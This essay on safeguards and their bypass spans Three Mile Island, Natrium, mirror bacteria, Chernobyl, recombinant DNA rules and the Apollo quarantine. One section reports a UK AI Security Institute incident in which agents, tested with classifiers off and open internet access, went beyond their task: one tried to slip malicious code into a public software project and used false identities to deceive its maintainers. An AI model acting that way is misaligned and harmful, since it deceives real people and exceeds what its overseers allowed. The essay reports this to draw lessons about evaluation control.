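An accident at the second reactor of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania tested both safeguards on 28 March 1979. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, while the control room instruments indicated it had closed. The emergency cooling came on, but the operators had no gauge for the water level around the core, and the readings they had suggested the system was too full. As the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* explains, they cut back the emergency water and the core overheated.

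The dispute of the early 1970s was about whether steam would keep the water out. At Three Mile Island, people turned the water down because they misunderstood what was happening. A test rig could have settled the dispute, but it would not have revealed the potential for this mistake.

For several years, most experts thought the fuel had suffered little damage. *Three Mile Island* (Rubin and Beckjord, 1994) reports that when investigators could finally look inside, they found that at least 45 per cent of the core, or 62 metric tons, had melted. About 19 tons had flowed to the bottom of the pressure vessel, where a patch of steel about a metre across reached roughly 1,100°C. The operators had restored emergency cooling water, which stopped the accident before the vessel failed.

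According to an NRC summary, the building held almost all the radioactive material that escaped from the reactor. The NRC estimates that the two million people in the area received an average dose of about one millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray. The greatest possible dose at the edge of the site was below 100 millirem, which is roughly the amount people there receive from natural sources in a year.

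Conditions were far worse inside the containment building, which was too contaminated to enter at first, according to *Three Mile Island* (2019), a history of the accident. The book says that workers also had an estimated 600,000 gallons of contaminated water to deal with at the plant. Because the building had held the radioactive gas, they had time to choose how and when to release it. In July 1980, more than a year after the accident, they vented about 43,000 curies of radioactive krypton and went in for the first time.

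The building at Three Mile Island withstood the most serious accident in the history of American commercial nuclear power, but that accident was less severe than the one the Ergen task force had doubted such a building could survive. The NRC describes the feared worst case as one in which melting fuel leads to a breach of the building's walls, and at Three Mile Island the fuel never left the pressure vessel. The building's survival therefore doesn't show that the task force was wrong.

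If the AEC had dropped the requirement for a containment building in 1967 because a full meltdown might destroy it, nothing would have held the material in 1979. Suppose a meltdown would cause a loss of 1,000 units without a building. In nine meltdowns out of ten, operators stop the melting inside the vessel, and the building reduces the loss to 10. In the tenth, the fuel escapes and the building makes no difference. The building would still cut the average loss per meltdown from 1,000 to 109.

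- Without the building, the average loss from a meltdown is 1,000.
- With it, the average loss is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 109.

The building prevents 89 per cent of the expected loss even though it is useless in the worst case. If the worst case accounted for nine meltdowns out of ten, the building would still prevent about 10 per cent. Planners can't determine the worst case's actual share of meltdowns from one accident, but they can work out how large that share would have to be before the building stopped being worth its cost.

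Even in the tenth case, containment may make some difference. The task force expected the molten fuel to take a few hours to a few days to escape. A barrier that fails after a day still gives the authorities a day to evacuate people, if they have a plan. In 1979 they were poorly prepared. The NRC afterwards told state and local authorities to plan for direct exposure within about ten miles of a plant and for contaminated food within about fifty. From August 1980, it would not grant a new operating licence without a satisfactory emergency plan.

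### Functional containment and the Natrium reactor

Some designers of new reactors argue that their reactors don't need a conventional containment building, because the accident it guards against can't happen in them. They propose "functional containment", a set of barriers that together keep radioactive material from reaching the environment. The barriers might include the fuel, its coating or cladding, the coolant and the reactor vessel.

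Most existing reactors are cooled by high-pressure water, which turns to steam if a pipe breaks, so they need a building strong enough to hold the steam. Many newer designs use a low-pressure coolant, or fuel that retains its radioactive material at very high temperatures. For these designs, the NRC therefore specifies how well the barriers must perform across a range of accidents and lets the designer choose the barriers. The NRC's staff set out this policy in a 2018 paper, SECY-18-0096, and the Commission approved it. A request to remove the building at an existing plant would instead fall under Regulatory Guide 1.174.

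The American company TerraPower is the first to use the approach for a commercial power reactor, according to Cowboy State Daily's *Full Speed Ahead* (2026). Its Natrium reactor at Kemmerer, Wyoming, will use liquid sodium as coolant. The NRC's project page lists a heat output of 840 megawatts and a containment type of "functional."

Sodium has a high boiling point and carries heat well, so the reactor can run at low pressure. It also burns in air and reacts violently with water. The United States has some experience with it from Fermi 1, a small sodium-cooled reactor in Michigan. In October 1966, the month the AEC set up the Ergen task force, two of Fermi 1's 103 fuel assemblies partly melted because two pieces of zirconium had come loose and blocked the coolant. The designers had added the pieces as a precaution, to spread out molten fuel if the reactor lost its coolant. No sodium leaked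 and the rest of the core stayed cool, which supports the claim that sodium is a good coolant. The accident also shows that an unfamiliar design can fail in a way its designers did not expect.

In November 2025 the NRC's advisory committee, the same body that had questioned the buildings in 1966, supported a construction permit for Natrium. It agreed with the staff that TerraPower could complete the detailed design and analysis before applying for an operating licence. But it said that functional containment, sodium fires and the size of the safety margins, among other subjects, would need special attention at that stage. The NRC staff also recommended the permit, and NRC (2026) announced on 4 March that the Commission had authorised it.

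Edwin Lyman, a physicist at UCS, criticised the design after the staff finished its review. He argued that sodium fires and rapid increases in power could damage the fuel, and that the plant would have no physical containment building as a backup. He also said that adding a building to a partly finished plant would be impractical if the NRC later found the functional containment inadequate.

Supporters of the permit can answer that it only lets TerraPower build the reactor. The company can't run it until the NRC has examined the complete design, and the NRC can refuse a licence if the barriers are not good enough. Supporters can also point out that a building designed to withstand high pressure would add little protection, because the reactor has no high-pressure steam to release.

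This reply addresses the immediate danger to the public, but not fully Lyman's point about timing. By the time the evidence on functional containment is complete, a refusal could mean abandoning a nearly finished plant. Money already spent should not affect a safety decision, but in 1971 a backlog of more than fifty applications was one reason the AEC hurried out its rules on emergency cooling. TerraPower and the NRC could reduce the pressure by settling the tests of the barriers early, while changes are still cheap.

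Barriers are not independent if they all depend on the fuel staying below a certain temperature, because one error in calculating that temperature would defeat them all. A separate building can protect people even when engineers have misunderstood the fuel. Anyone who wants to leave out the building needs to show that at least one of the remaining barriers would do the same.

### Mirror bacteria

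Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right glove. Life on Earth uses only one form of each of its main building blocks. A mirror bacterium would be made from the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, and the scientists who have studied the risk think doing so would take at least a decade and large investments.

In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had hoped to create mirror cells, published a warning in *Science* titled *Confronting risks of mirror life*. They argued that immune systems in people, animals and plants might fail to detect or destroy a mirror bacterium, because they recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules. The viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be able to attack it either. The scientists could not rule out that it would spread through many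 ecosystems and cause fatal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans.

They considered containment and judged it inadequate, because people make mistakes even in secure laboratories. Scientists could design the organism so that it could not survive outside, but that safeguard might fail, or someone might deliberately remove it. One escape could be enough to cause great harm, and there might be no way to reverse it. They therefore recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria, even with built-in containment, unless compelling new evidence shows that the bacteria would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They also asked funders not to support attempts to create them. They did not object to research on individual mirror molecules, some of which may be useful as medicines.

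Ting Zhu, who studies mirror molecules at Westlake University in China, argued in *Nature* in 2025 that the danger is too remote to justify restrictions that could hold back useful work, and asked for a clear distinction between research on mirror molecules and attempts to create mirror life. A mirror bacterium might also fail to find enough food in a world built from the opposite molecules. Some nutrients are the same in both forms, but no one knows how well such an organism would grow in nature.

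The first objection is mainly about where to draw the line. It does little to weaken the recommendation against making a complete organism, and a distant danger makes that recommendation easier to follow, because scientists give up little by not doing something they can't yet do. The second objection could in principle change the conclusion, because it concerns whether an escape would do any harm. In 2025, UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror life. The recommendation does not bind governments.

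Particle colliders had no containment either, but their defenders could cite the long record of similar collisions caused by cosmic rays. Biologists know of no natural mirror bacteria, so they have no comparable record to show that an escape would be harmless.

### Choosing what to do instead

If the predicted accident would defeat the backup, planners can look for a stronger one. This works if they know what the barrier will have to withstand and can test it under those conditions. Westinghouse could do neither for its core catcher in 1966. When the load is unknown, a stronger barrier may only make planners overconfident.

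If the experimenters can't strengthen the barrier, they can try to stop the accident at an earlier stage, as the AEC did with emergency cooling and as OpenAI did in 2026 when it moved away from relying on sandboxes alone. The new safeguard needs its own tests before the experiment depends on it. Those tests should include the people who operate it, because operators at Three Mile Island cut back the emergency cooling during the accident.

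Planners should usually keep the old barrier while they do this, if it would contain a smaller accident or delay a large one. They still have to check that it does no harm, because safety equipment can itself cause an accident. At Fermi 1, a loose piece of safety equipment caused fuel to melt. They also can't count on the barrier in the worst case, so the emergency plan has to work even if the building fails.

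Moving the experiment farther away or making it smaller helps when distance or smaller scale reduces the harm. Radioactive fallout usually thins out as it travels, and a reactor running at lower power has less decay heat to remove. Neither change helps much with an organism that can reproduce, because a single surviving cell could grow into a population and spread far from the laboratory.

For mirror bacteria, the remaining safeguard is not to create them, because an escape could not be reversed. Scientists would give up whatever they might have learned or made with the organisms, but they could still create them later if convincing evidence of safety appears.

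## When the experiment requires a safeguard to be switched off

Some tests can't be done with every protection active. The engineers in the workshop can't film a bursting tank through a closed lid. A building manager has to cut the mains to test the emergency lights. If a filter blocks an AI model's attempts, a laboratory learns little about how much the model could help a hacker.

Switching off a safeguard for a test is different from judging it unnecessary. A new calculation showing that the tank will hold makes the lid less valuable. If the planners remove the lid only to film the tank, a burst is still just as likely, so they need other protection while the lid is off and need the lid back afterwards. Engineers call this temporary removal a bypass. It can last longer than intended, or the experiment can drift into conditions that nobody considered when they approved the bypass. Both happened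 at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine in April 1986.

### The turbine test at Chernobyl

The test was meant to improve safety. If the station lost its electricity supply, the diesel generators would take time to start. World Nuclear Association's *Sequence of Events* explains that the staff wanted to know whether the slowing turbine could power the main cooling pumps in the meantime. The reactor's designers had counted on this, but the fourth unit had been running since December 1983 without anyone testing it. In a trial the year before the accident, according to NEI Magazine, the voltage fell too quickly, so engineers had two new voltage regulators to try.

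The most useful account of what followed is the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), in which INSAG revised its 1986 report. The earlier report relied on accounts from Soviet officials, who blamed the operators almost entirely. The revision reprints two later Soviet investigations and puts more of the blame on the reactor's design.

The plant treated the test as an electrical one. A commission set up by the Soviet nuclear regulator, whose report the IAEA reprints, considered this a mistake because the test changed the power supply to essential pumps and interfered with protection systems. It thought the test needed approval from the reactor's designers and the regulator, although national rules did not require the plant's managers to seek it.

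The 1986 report listed three protections that the staff had disabled. INSAG's revised findings on each are less damning.

| Protection | What the staff did | Authority | Effect on the accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency core cooling | Closed its valves at 14:00 on 25 April | The Chief Engineer, as a step in the test programme | None |
| Automatic shutdown if both turbines stop | Blocked it at about 00:43 on 26 April | Plant procedures, which required this at low power | It would probably not have saved the reactor, and might have destroyed it slightly sooner |
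| Shutdown if the water in the steam drums runs low | Left it at the lower of two settings | None: a procedure called for the higher setting | None, because the lower setting still worked |

The staff began reducing power early on 25 April. At 14:00, just as they disconnected the emergency cooling, the controller of the Kiev electricity grid asked them to postpone the test and keep generating. They ran the reactor at half power until 23:10 and left the emergency cooling off.

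The programme called for a test at 700 megawatts of heat or more. At 00:28, while an operator was switching between two automatic control systems, the power fell to about 30 megawatts. INSAG first blamed operator error, but later evidence left the cause uncertain. The reactor was also accumulating xenon, a by-product of fission that absorbs neutrons and builds up after a cut in power. To compensate, the operators withdrew most of the control rods, which also absorb neutrons. They raised the power to only 200 megawatts and decided to run the test at that level.

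No rule prohibited running the reactor at 200 megawatts, though INSAG says there should have been one. The operators did break a rule that required them to shut down if the control rods in the core were equivalent to fewer than 15 fully inserted rods. A calculation after the accident put the figure at about eight. The operators probably didn't know this, because the equipment that calculated the figure was about 50 metres from the control desk, took 10 to 15 minutes, and had become unreliable that night.

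The test began at 01:23:04, and for about half a minute the readings stayed within the expected range. At 01:23:40 an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button, for reasons the commission could not establish. Each control rod had a graphite section below the part that absorbed neutrons. As a fully withdrawn rod came down, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite, so the reaction there sped up. That produced steam, which in this type of reactor sped up the reaction further, and the surge destroyed the reactor within seconds. INSAG isn't certain what started the surge but thinks the rods were probably decisive.

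### What the disconnected cooling did show

INSAG concluded that disconnecting the emergency cooling had no effect on how the accident started or developed. The system was meant to replace water lost through a broken pipe and could not have stopped a surge in power. Even if connected, it probably wouldn't have started, because the sensors that triggered it were in the compartments around the pipes and the break occurred inside the core. The commission also found no record of a signal to switch it on.

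The disconnection still shows how the plant managed its safeguards. The Chief Engineer had approved it for a test, which was then put off for nine hours. The staff could have reopened the valves when the grid controller called and closed them again that night. INSAG accepts that the approval was valid but points out that it could cover the delay only if running at half power had been part of the test, "which it clearly was not". The commission was stricter and counted the complete disconnection as a violation, because another procedure required the system to be ready whenever the staff heated the cooling circuit above 100°C after maintenance.

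INSAG saw this as a sign of poor "safety culture", a term it had coined in its 1986 report for the attitudes and habits that make people put safety first. Operators could disable some protections by connecting a wire between two accessible terminals. INSAG thought the staff took such steps too lightly and that their written procedures were too lax about them.

Nobody had switched off the safeguard that mattered most, the shutdown rods. They were connected and responded to the button, but the operators had withdrawn so many of them so far that the rods could not stop the reaction quickly and at first made it worse. A complete list of bypasses would have included the emergency cooling and the turbine signal, but not the rods. Planners therefore need to ask how the experiment will affect the safeguards that stay on, as well as which ones it requires them to turn off.

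They could have known about the rods, because engineers at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania had discovered the effect in 1983. The chief designer told the other plants about it and promised to restrict how far operators could withdraw the rods, but the restriction was never imposed. INSAG notes that there were no compensatory measures either. People apparently believed the conditions in which the effect mattered would never arise.

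INSAG criticizes the decision to continue at 200 megawatts most harshly. The operators changed the test on the spot, although they knew the reactor was in a very different state from the one planned. INSAG says they should have stopped while others evaluated the change. The commission thinks the accident might not have happened at 700 megawatts, though nobody had done the studies to confirm this.

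### Chicago Pile-1

A reactor can't start with all its control rods in place, so the builders of the first one had to remove a safeguard. On 2 December 1942, a team led by the physicist Enrico Fermi started Chicago Pile-1, a stack of graphite and uranium in a rackets court under the stands of a football ground at the University of Chicago. The reactor was in the middle of a city and had no containment building, radiation shield or cooling system.

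The team had several ways to stop it:

- George Weil, a physicist, moved the last control rod by hand and could push it back in.
- A second rod would drop automatically if the neutron count passed a set level.
- A weighted rod hung from a rope, and Norman Hilberry stood by with an axe to cut it.
- Three men on a platform above the pile were ready to flood it with a cadmium solution, which absorbs neutrons.

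These layers worked in different ways, so a jammed motor or a power cut would not have disabled them all. The team also saw the automatic rod work that morning, when it dropped because they had set its trigger too low. They reset it and that afternoon ran the pile for less than half an hour at about half a watt, whereas the Chernobyl test took place at 400 million times that power.

Arthur Compton, who ran the laboratory, had meant to build the pile in a forest outside Chicago, but a labour dispute delayed the building there. Fermi persuaded him that the city site was safe. Part of the argument was that a few of the neutrons from fission, less than 1 per cent, emerge after a delay of seconds or longer. As long as the reaction depends on these delayed neutrons, its power rises slowly. In Fermi's run it doubled about every two minutes, which left plenty of time for a man with an axe to cut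 the rope holding the emergency control rod. Because the pile would run at low power, it would also produce very little radioactive material for a containment building to hold.

Fermi's team had a better case than Chernobyl's operators. They kept the hazard small, and the rods they withdrew would still work if reinserted. But the men with the axe and the cadmium could help only if the power rose slowly, so this backup depended on the same physics as the forecast. If the reaction had grown fast enough to continue without the delayed neutrons, they would have acted too late. The approval was also weak. Compton did not consult the university's president, because he expected a refusal and thought it would be wrong. The physics turned out to be right, but nobody responsible for the people nearby had a chance to question it.

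### How engineers control a bypass now

After the accident, Soviet engineers changed reactors of the Chernobyl type. According to the IAEA account, the changes included an operating limit meant to prevent staff from bypassing the emergency shutdown system while the reactor was at power, and a two-key system for any bypass. Requiring two keys makes it harder for one person to act on impulse, but it would not have prevented the disconnection of the emergency cooling, which the Chief Engineer had already approved.

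Approval for a bypass should therefore include a time limit, the name of the person who can grant or extend the bypass, a compensatory measure, the conditions for stopping, and a way for staff to prove that the safeguard has been restored.

An American nuclear plant's operating licence includes technical specifications, which set out what equipment must work and how long operators have to respond if it doesn't. The NRC's standard version for Westinghouse reactors requires two separate sets of emergency cooling equipment when the reactor is at power. If one set is out of service but the plant can still deliver the full flow of one set, the operators have 72 hours to restore it and, if they fail, another six hours to shut the reactor down. If the plant can't deliver that flow, they must begin preparing for shutdown within an hour and complete it within seven.

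The comparison with Chernobyl is rough because the designs differ. Chernobyl's operators ran their reactor at half power for more than nine hours with all the emergency cooling disconnected. The American limits would have required them to shut it down by 21:00, before the final power reduction began. The emergency cooling turned out to be irrelevant to the accident, but the limit would still have applied, because nobody could have known at 14:00 what kind of accident was coming.

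The approver needs to understand what the test does to the whole system. If an American nuclear plant's safety analysis doesn't describe a test, the operator has to check it against a set of criteria, including whether it would noticeably raise the chance of an accident. This applies even if the test is called "electrical". If the test fails the check, the operator needs approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) before running it.

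A compensatory measure should do at least part of the missing safeguard's job. A guard who patrols while the sprinklers are off is a poor replacement unless he can also put out a fire. If nothing can do the job, the planners can reduce the hazard instead, as Fermi did by keeping the power low.

Stopping conditions work best when they are numbers that the staff can read during the test. Chernobyl had a clear limit for its control rods, but the operators couldn't see when they had crossed it. A change to the plan should also be a stopping condition. If the test can't start in the approved state, the approval has lapsed, and the team has to restore the safeguard while someone else reviews the new plan.

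Proving that a safeguard has been restored requires testing it, because a record that someone switched it back on may be wrong. When Three Mile Island's main water supply to its steam generators failed in 1979, the backup pumps started, but two closed valves blocked the water for eight minutes. The most likely explanation is that staff had left the valves closed after a test two days earlier. Finding the fault would have required checking the whole path from the pumps to the steam generators, because the pumps alone would have looked ready.

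### The UK AI Security Institute's runs of July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. From 25 to 28 July 2026, some of the agents it was testing acted against real people and organisations on the internet, about two weeks after OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a different evaluation. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported AISI's disclosure on 4 August.

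AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a comparison of two cyber ranges, simulated networks where an agent has to solve a security challenge such as finding a protected piece of data. The institute ran seven models a total of 122 times and chose to do so without two protections. It gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. It also disabled the developers' classifiers, which normally block dangerous behaviour, because they would have hidden what the models could do.

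In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions that AISI had not authorized. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to deceive its maintainers, one of whom rejected the code. AISI found no real-world harm from these actions, but says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being alert.

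| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

These figures are a poor guide to how often such behaviour would occur elsewhere. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by one agent. The runs were also not independent, because later agents found and used material that an earlier one had left online. AISI can't tell how far the agents understood that their targets were real.

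The developer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) was surprised that the agents had no network restrictions, but with the classifiers off as well, he found the result "entirely unsurprising". AISI did run the agents in virtual machines that kept them away from its other systems, and no agent tried to break out. That boundary protected AISI, but AISI had turned off the classifiers and network restrictions that would have protected everyone else. Keeping either one could have partly made up for the absence of the other.

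There was a strong case for disabling the classifiers, since a model's full ability can't be tested with them on, but a weaker one for open internet access. The agents needed to download tools, which they could do without being able to contact strangers. AISI already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations, so a narrower bypass might have served the same purpose.

AISI had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier models and admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved. Like the permission to disconnect Chernobyl's emergency cooling, the decision stayed in force after the conditions it was made for had changed. An approval that expired with each new model would have forced the institute to reconsider, while a time limit in hours would not have helped much.

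AISI had no adequate compensatory measure. It had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran, and its general security monitoring raised the alarm only when it detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The most serious sequence lasted 34.5 hours, according to Willison's description of a timeline in AISI's technical report. AISI also had not told the agents to stay off the open internet or to avoid deceiving people, because it had not been clear that models trained to behave well needed such instructions.

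Some runs also departed from the plan. An error in the instructions led agents to believe they could solve the challenge only by going outside its intended scope. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards this behaviour, but the error does not fully explain it, since agents also went outside the scope in some runs where they had everything they needed. Checking that each task was solvable would have removed one cause but not the others.

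The institute did much better at stopping the runs. Within an hour of the alert, it had ended all of them and isolated the machines. It also disabled internal access to the most capable models.

In August AISI announced that it would build finer network controls into its cyber ranges and require a reason for internet access each time, instead of granting it by default. It is also adding monitoring that can flag or block actions during a run, and checks that tasks are correctly specified and solvable. It is searching past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed, and intends to have METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, review the incident.

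The new controls could make the tests less informative. An agent that can reach only an approved list of websites may fail at something a real attacker could do, and AISI might then underestimate the model. AISI says it wants to keep the tests realistic while constraining them. It could check how much the restrictions affect the results by running the same challenge with the approved list and with a larger simulated internet, in which every person and organisation is fictional.

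## Relax the measures in stages as evidence arrives

A bypass lasts only as long as the test, but planners can permanently remove other safeguards that they adopted before anyone knew how dangerous the work was, once it has proved safer than they feared. The evidence for this usually arrives gradually. Removing the measures in stages keeps each decision small and leaves some protection in place if the evidence is wrong. American biologists relaxed their safeguards for gene splicing this way from 1976, and NASA did the same with its quarantine for people and rocks from the Moon.

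### Containment for recombinant DNA

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms, and often put it into bacteria, which copy it as they multiply. In the early 1970s the biochemist Paul Berg joined the DNA of SV40, a monkey virus, to that of lambda, a virus that infects bacteria, and planned to put the result into *Escherichia coli*. Invention & Technology's *The Dna Dilemma* relates that colleagues led by Robert Pollack of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory objected. *E. coli* lives in the human gut, and SV40 causes tumours in mice and can turn human cells cancerous. Nobody knew what would happen if bacteria carrying SV40 genes escaped.

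Berg postponed the experiment, and in 1974 he and other biologists asked their colleagues to hold off on the experiments that worried them most. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines that let most of the work go ahead under containment. The guidelines gave each type of experiment a level of physical containment and a level of biological containment, as Talbot (1983) explains in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*.

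Physical containment keeps the organism in the laboratory. Its levels range from P1, a laboratory with standard equipment, to P4, a laboratory specially designed for dangerous or epidemic germs, according to a historical note from the National Institutes of Health. Biological containment uses an organism that would survive poorly outside the laboratory.

| Level | What it required |
|---|---|
| P1 | An ordinary laboratory and careful technique |
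| P2 | Restricted access, and precautions against airborne droplets |
| P3 | Safety cabinets, and air pressure kept low so that air flows inwards |
| P4 | A sealed facility of the kind used for the most dangerous germs |
| EK1 | K-12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli* that survives poorly in the gut |
| EK2 | A K-12 strain weakened so that no more than one cell in 100 million could keep the inserted DNA going outside the laboratory |
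| EK3 | An EK2 strain whose weakness tests in animals or people had confirmed |

The 1976 guidelines let biologists trade some physical containment for biological containment. For DNA from primates, they accepted either P4 physical containment with EK2 biological containment, or P3 with EK3. The two kinds also tend to fail for different reasons. A technician who forgets to close a cabinet defeats the physical barrier, but the bacteria are still weakened. The guidelines banned a few experiments altogether, including any deliberate release into the environment.

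### The polyoma experiment

Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of the NIH led a test designed to give the feared accident a good chance of happening. Their team put the complete DNA of polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily, into *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice by mouth and by injection. Antibodies in the blood would reveal even a mild infection. The team worked at P4 with EK2 bacteria, so containment stayed in place while they tested whether it was needed.

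They also needed to know how infectious the viral DNA was by itself, without the virus's protein coat. *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters* (Israel, Chan and colleagues, 1979) reported that injected DNA was 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient than the whole virus at infecting mice. Even so, the average infective dose by injection was only a thousandth to a ten-thousandth of a microgram. Mice that ate micrograms of the DNA, at least 1,000 times that dose, did not become infected. The injections also showed that the researchers could detect an infection when there was one, which makes the negative result from feeding more convincing.

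Mice that received bacteria carrying a single copy of the viral DNA did not become infected by either route. Polyoma's DNA is normally a closed circle. To insert it, the researchers had to cut the circle open, and a mouse cell could not easily close it again. When they joined two copies end to end and put them in lambda, a cell could rebuild a complete circle from the pair. Some mice injected with this material did become infected, though it was far less infectious than polyoma itself.

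### How the NIH relaxed the rules

The NIH loosened the guidelines over about six years:

1. In December 1978 it lowered the containment levels for many experiments and exempted some classes, such as those joining DNA from organisms that already exchange genes in nature.
2. In January 1980 it allowed most experiments in K-12 at P1 with EK1, the lowest levels of both kinds.
3. In 1981 it exempted most K-12 work from the guidelines.
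4. In April 1982 it replaced the remaining bans with case-by-case review. It also rejected a proposal to make the guidelines voluntary, so they still bound institutions that took its money.

A later edition's *Appendix I. Biological Containment* lists EK1 and EK2 but no longer lists EK3. The guidelines stayed in place, and the NIH could still add to them. In July 1994, after many earlier amendments, it announced new appendices on containment for research with plants and animals (Federal Register, 1994).

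Critics argued that the relaxation came before the evidence justified it. The December 1978 revision came about three months before the main polyoma papers appeared. The biologists Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon objected in *Nature* in 1979 that supporters had given too little weight to the mice that did become infected. The historian Susan Wright later argued that biologists were anxious to prevent legislation and keep up with competitors. In her account, they narrowed the question to whether K-12 could cause an epidemic, which was easier to answer than whether it might pass its new genes to hardier bacteria or harm a laboratory worker.

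Defenders of the NIH could reply that its officials did not have to wait for publication, because Rowe and Martin worked there. The infections also required doubled DNA and an injection, and an escaped gut bacterium would not reach people by injection. Talbot, an NIH official and therefore hardly neutral, still described the risks as hypothetical in 1983, after seven years of experiments.

The polyoma results were good evidence for relaxing the rules on viral DNA in K-12, but much weaker evidence about, for example, toxin genes, because bacteria that made a toxin could do harm without infecting anyone with a virus. The NIH partly allowed for this in its 1982 rules, which kept genes for the most potent toxins under special review. The critics had a stronger objection to the order of events. If the NIH had announced in 1976 which results would justify each step, they would have found it much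 harder to accuse the agency of finding reasons for what biologists already wanted to do.

### The Apollo quarantine

In 1962 the astronomer Carl Sagan warned that astronauts might bring back organisms that could destroy life on Earth (Carter, 2001, *Moon Rocks and Moon Germs*). Although he thought the possibility remote, NASA agreed to isolate everything that had touched the Moon, and an Interagency Committee on Back Contamination oversaw the work.

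The isolation was supposed to start in lunar orbit. The astronauts would vacuum dust off their suits, and a current of gas would flow from the command module into the lunar module to keep the remaining dust out of the command module. Filters would clean the air on the 63-hour trip home. At splashdown, according to Time, a frogman would open the hatch just long enough to toss in three isolation garments. The astronauts would put them on, go aboard the recovery ship and shut themselves in a converted trailer, which would travel to the Lunar Receiving Laboratory in Houston. They would stay in quarantine until 21 days after leaving the Moon.

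Containment was weakest in the ocean, where a valve on the floating capsule blew cabin air outside and the astronauts had to open the hatch to get out. Apollo Explorer's *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, a history of the lunar missions, describes how the committee pressed for a filter on the valve. Engineers in Houston answered that a filter would weaken the ventilation too much and that fitting one in a rough sea would endanger the divers. They also refused to lift the closed capsule onto the ship with the crew inside because they thought it too dangerous.

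In April 1969 the committee's chairman, David Sencer, wrote to NASA's administrator that a leak during recovery would make the rest of the expensive quarantine useless. The committee had considered recommending a delay, but instead it asked for a filter on all later missions, and on the first one only if adding it would not delay the launch.

The committee staged containment in the wrong order. It accepted the weakest containment for the first mission, which needed the strongest because nobody had yet examined a Moon rock. By the time a filter was ready, the scientists would know more about the dust and need the filter less.

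Houston's objection deserves some weight, since drowning was a real danger and the risk from lunar germs was remote. But the world had about 3.6 billion people in 1969, so even a one in a billion chance of killing everyone meant 3.6 expected deaths, more than the loss of the entire crew of three. The filter or the closed lift would have removed only part of that risk, because the germs might still have escaped later.

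Sencer's complaint applies to the whole Apollo quarantine, which had little defence in depth. It was mostly a chain in which the spacecraft, the transfer, the trailer and the laboratory each had to hold in turn. If each of five links independently has a 90 per cent chance of holding, the chance that all five hold is only 59 per cent.

### What officials knew

In *One Small Step for Man, One Giant Leap for Moon Microbes?*, Degroot (2023) used archives to compare NASA's assurances with its preparations. According to a Deccan Herald report on the paper, Degroot found that officials knew lunar germs could pose an unlikely but existential threat and that the quarantine would probably not stop them. Scientists at a 1964 conference had considered quarantine both necessary and futile, hoping at best to slow the germs down until someone developed a countermeasure. A year later, a NASA official wrote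 that the agency was morally obliged to prevent contamination even if this changed a mission's weight, cost or schedule.

Containment failed in every laboratory in the receiving building during a rehearsal in March 1969, although NASA told the public that it could protect the planet. Tests had been finding faults in the autoclaves, which sterilise equipment with steam, for almost a year, according to Degroot, quoted by IFLScience. The engineers ran out of time to fix the faults.

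The emergency rules were also flawed because they called for moving a seriously ill astronaut from quarantine to a hospital. The illness that the quarantine was meant to contain would therefore have been a reason to end the quarantine.

On 24 July 1969 the returning Apollo 11 capsule vented its air and the crew opened the hatch at sea. The astronauts later found salt water inside their isolation garments. The next day a technician picked up a film magazine that Buzz Aldrin had dropped on the Moon and got black dust on his hand. Apollo Explorer also records a torn glove on 1 August that sent two technicians into quarantine, and an autoclave leak on 5 August that exposed four more people. According to the Deccan Herald report, 24 workers were exposed in the weeks after the crew's return.

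### Tests on Moon dust, and the end of quarantine

In the laboratory, scientists tested whether lunar dust could harm living things. *Quarantine Testing and Biocharacterization of Lunar Materials*, by Taylor, Mieszkuc and colleagues, reports that they exposed 35 species of plant and 15 species of animal, from oysters and cockroaches to quail and mice, to material from Apollo 11 and 12. They also injected extracts into eggs and cell cultures to look for viruses, and tried to grow microbes at four temperatures in three atmospheres.

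Nothing from the Moon grew. Many of the plants did better with the dust, which supplied nutrients. Many oysters died in the Apollo 11 and 14 tests, but they died in all the groups, so the dust was not the obvious cause. Disinfectant killed some of the fish. The strangest result came from a mixture of soil from two Apollo 11 core tubes. Culture media that had been in contact with it killed every species of microbe tested. The scientists could not repeat the effect with other samples from the cores and never explained it.

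The committee reviewed the evidence in January 1970, after two successful landings. According to Apollo Explorer, it recommended that NASA stop isolating crews but keep testing the samples behind containment. In February the Space Science Board, which advised NASA on behalf of the National Academy of Sciences, agreed in principle but kept the quarantine for Apollo 13, because that mission was bound for the highlands, whereas the first two had landed on the dark plains called maria. Apollo 13 never landed, and NASA kept the quarantine for Apollo 14, whose crew was to take a deep core sample that might differ from surface material.

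NASA's George Low signed the decision to end the quarantine in April 1971. The scientists cut the biological tests for Apollo 15 to a third of the earlier number. For Apollo 16 and 17, they stopped using whole animals and tested only on animal cells. The committee kept meeting until the last mission.

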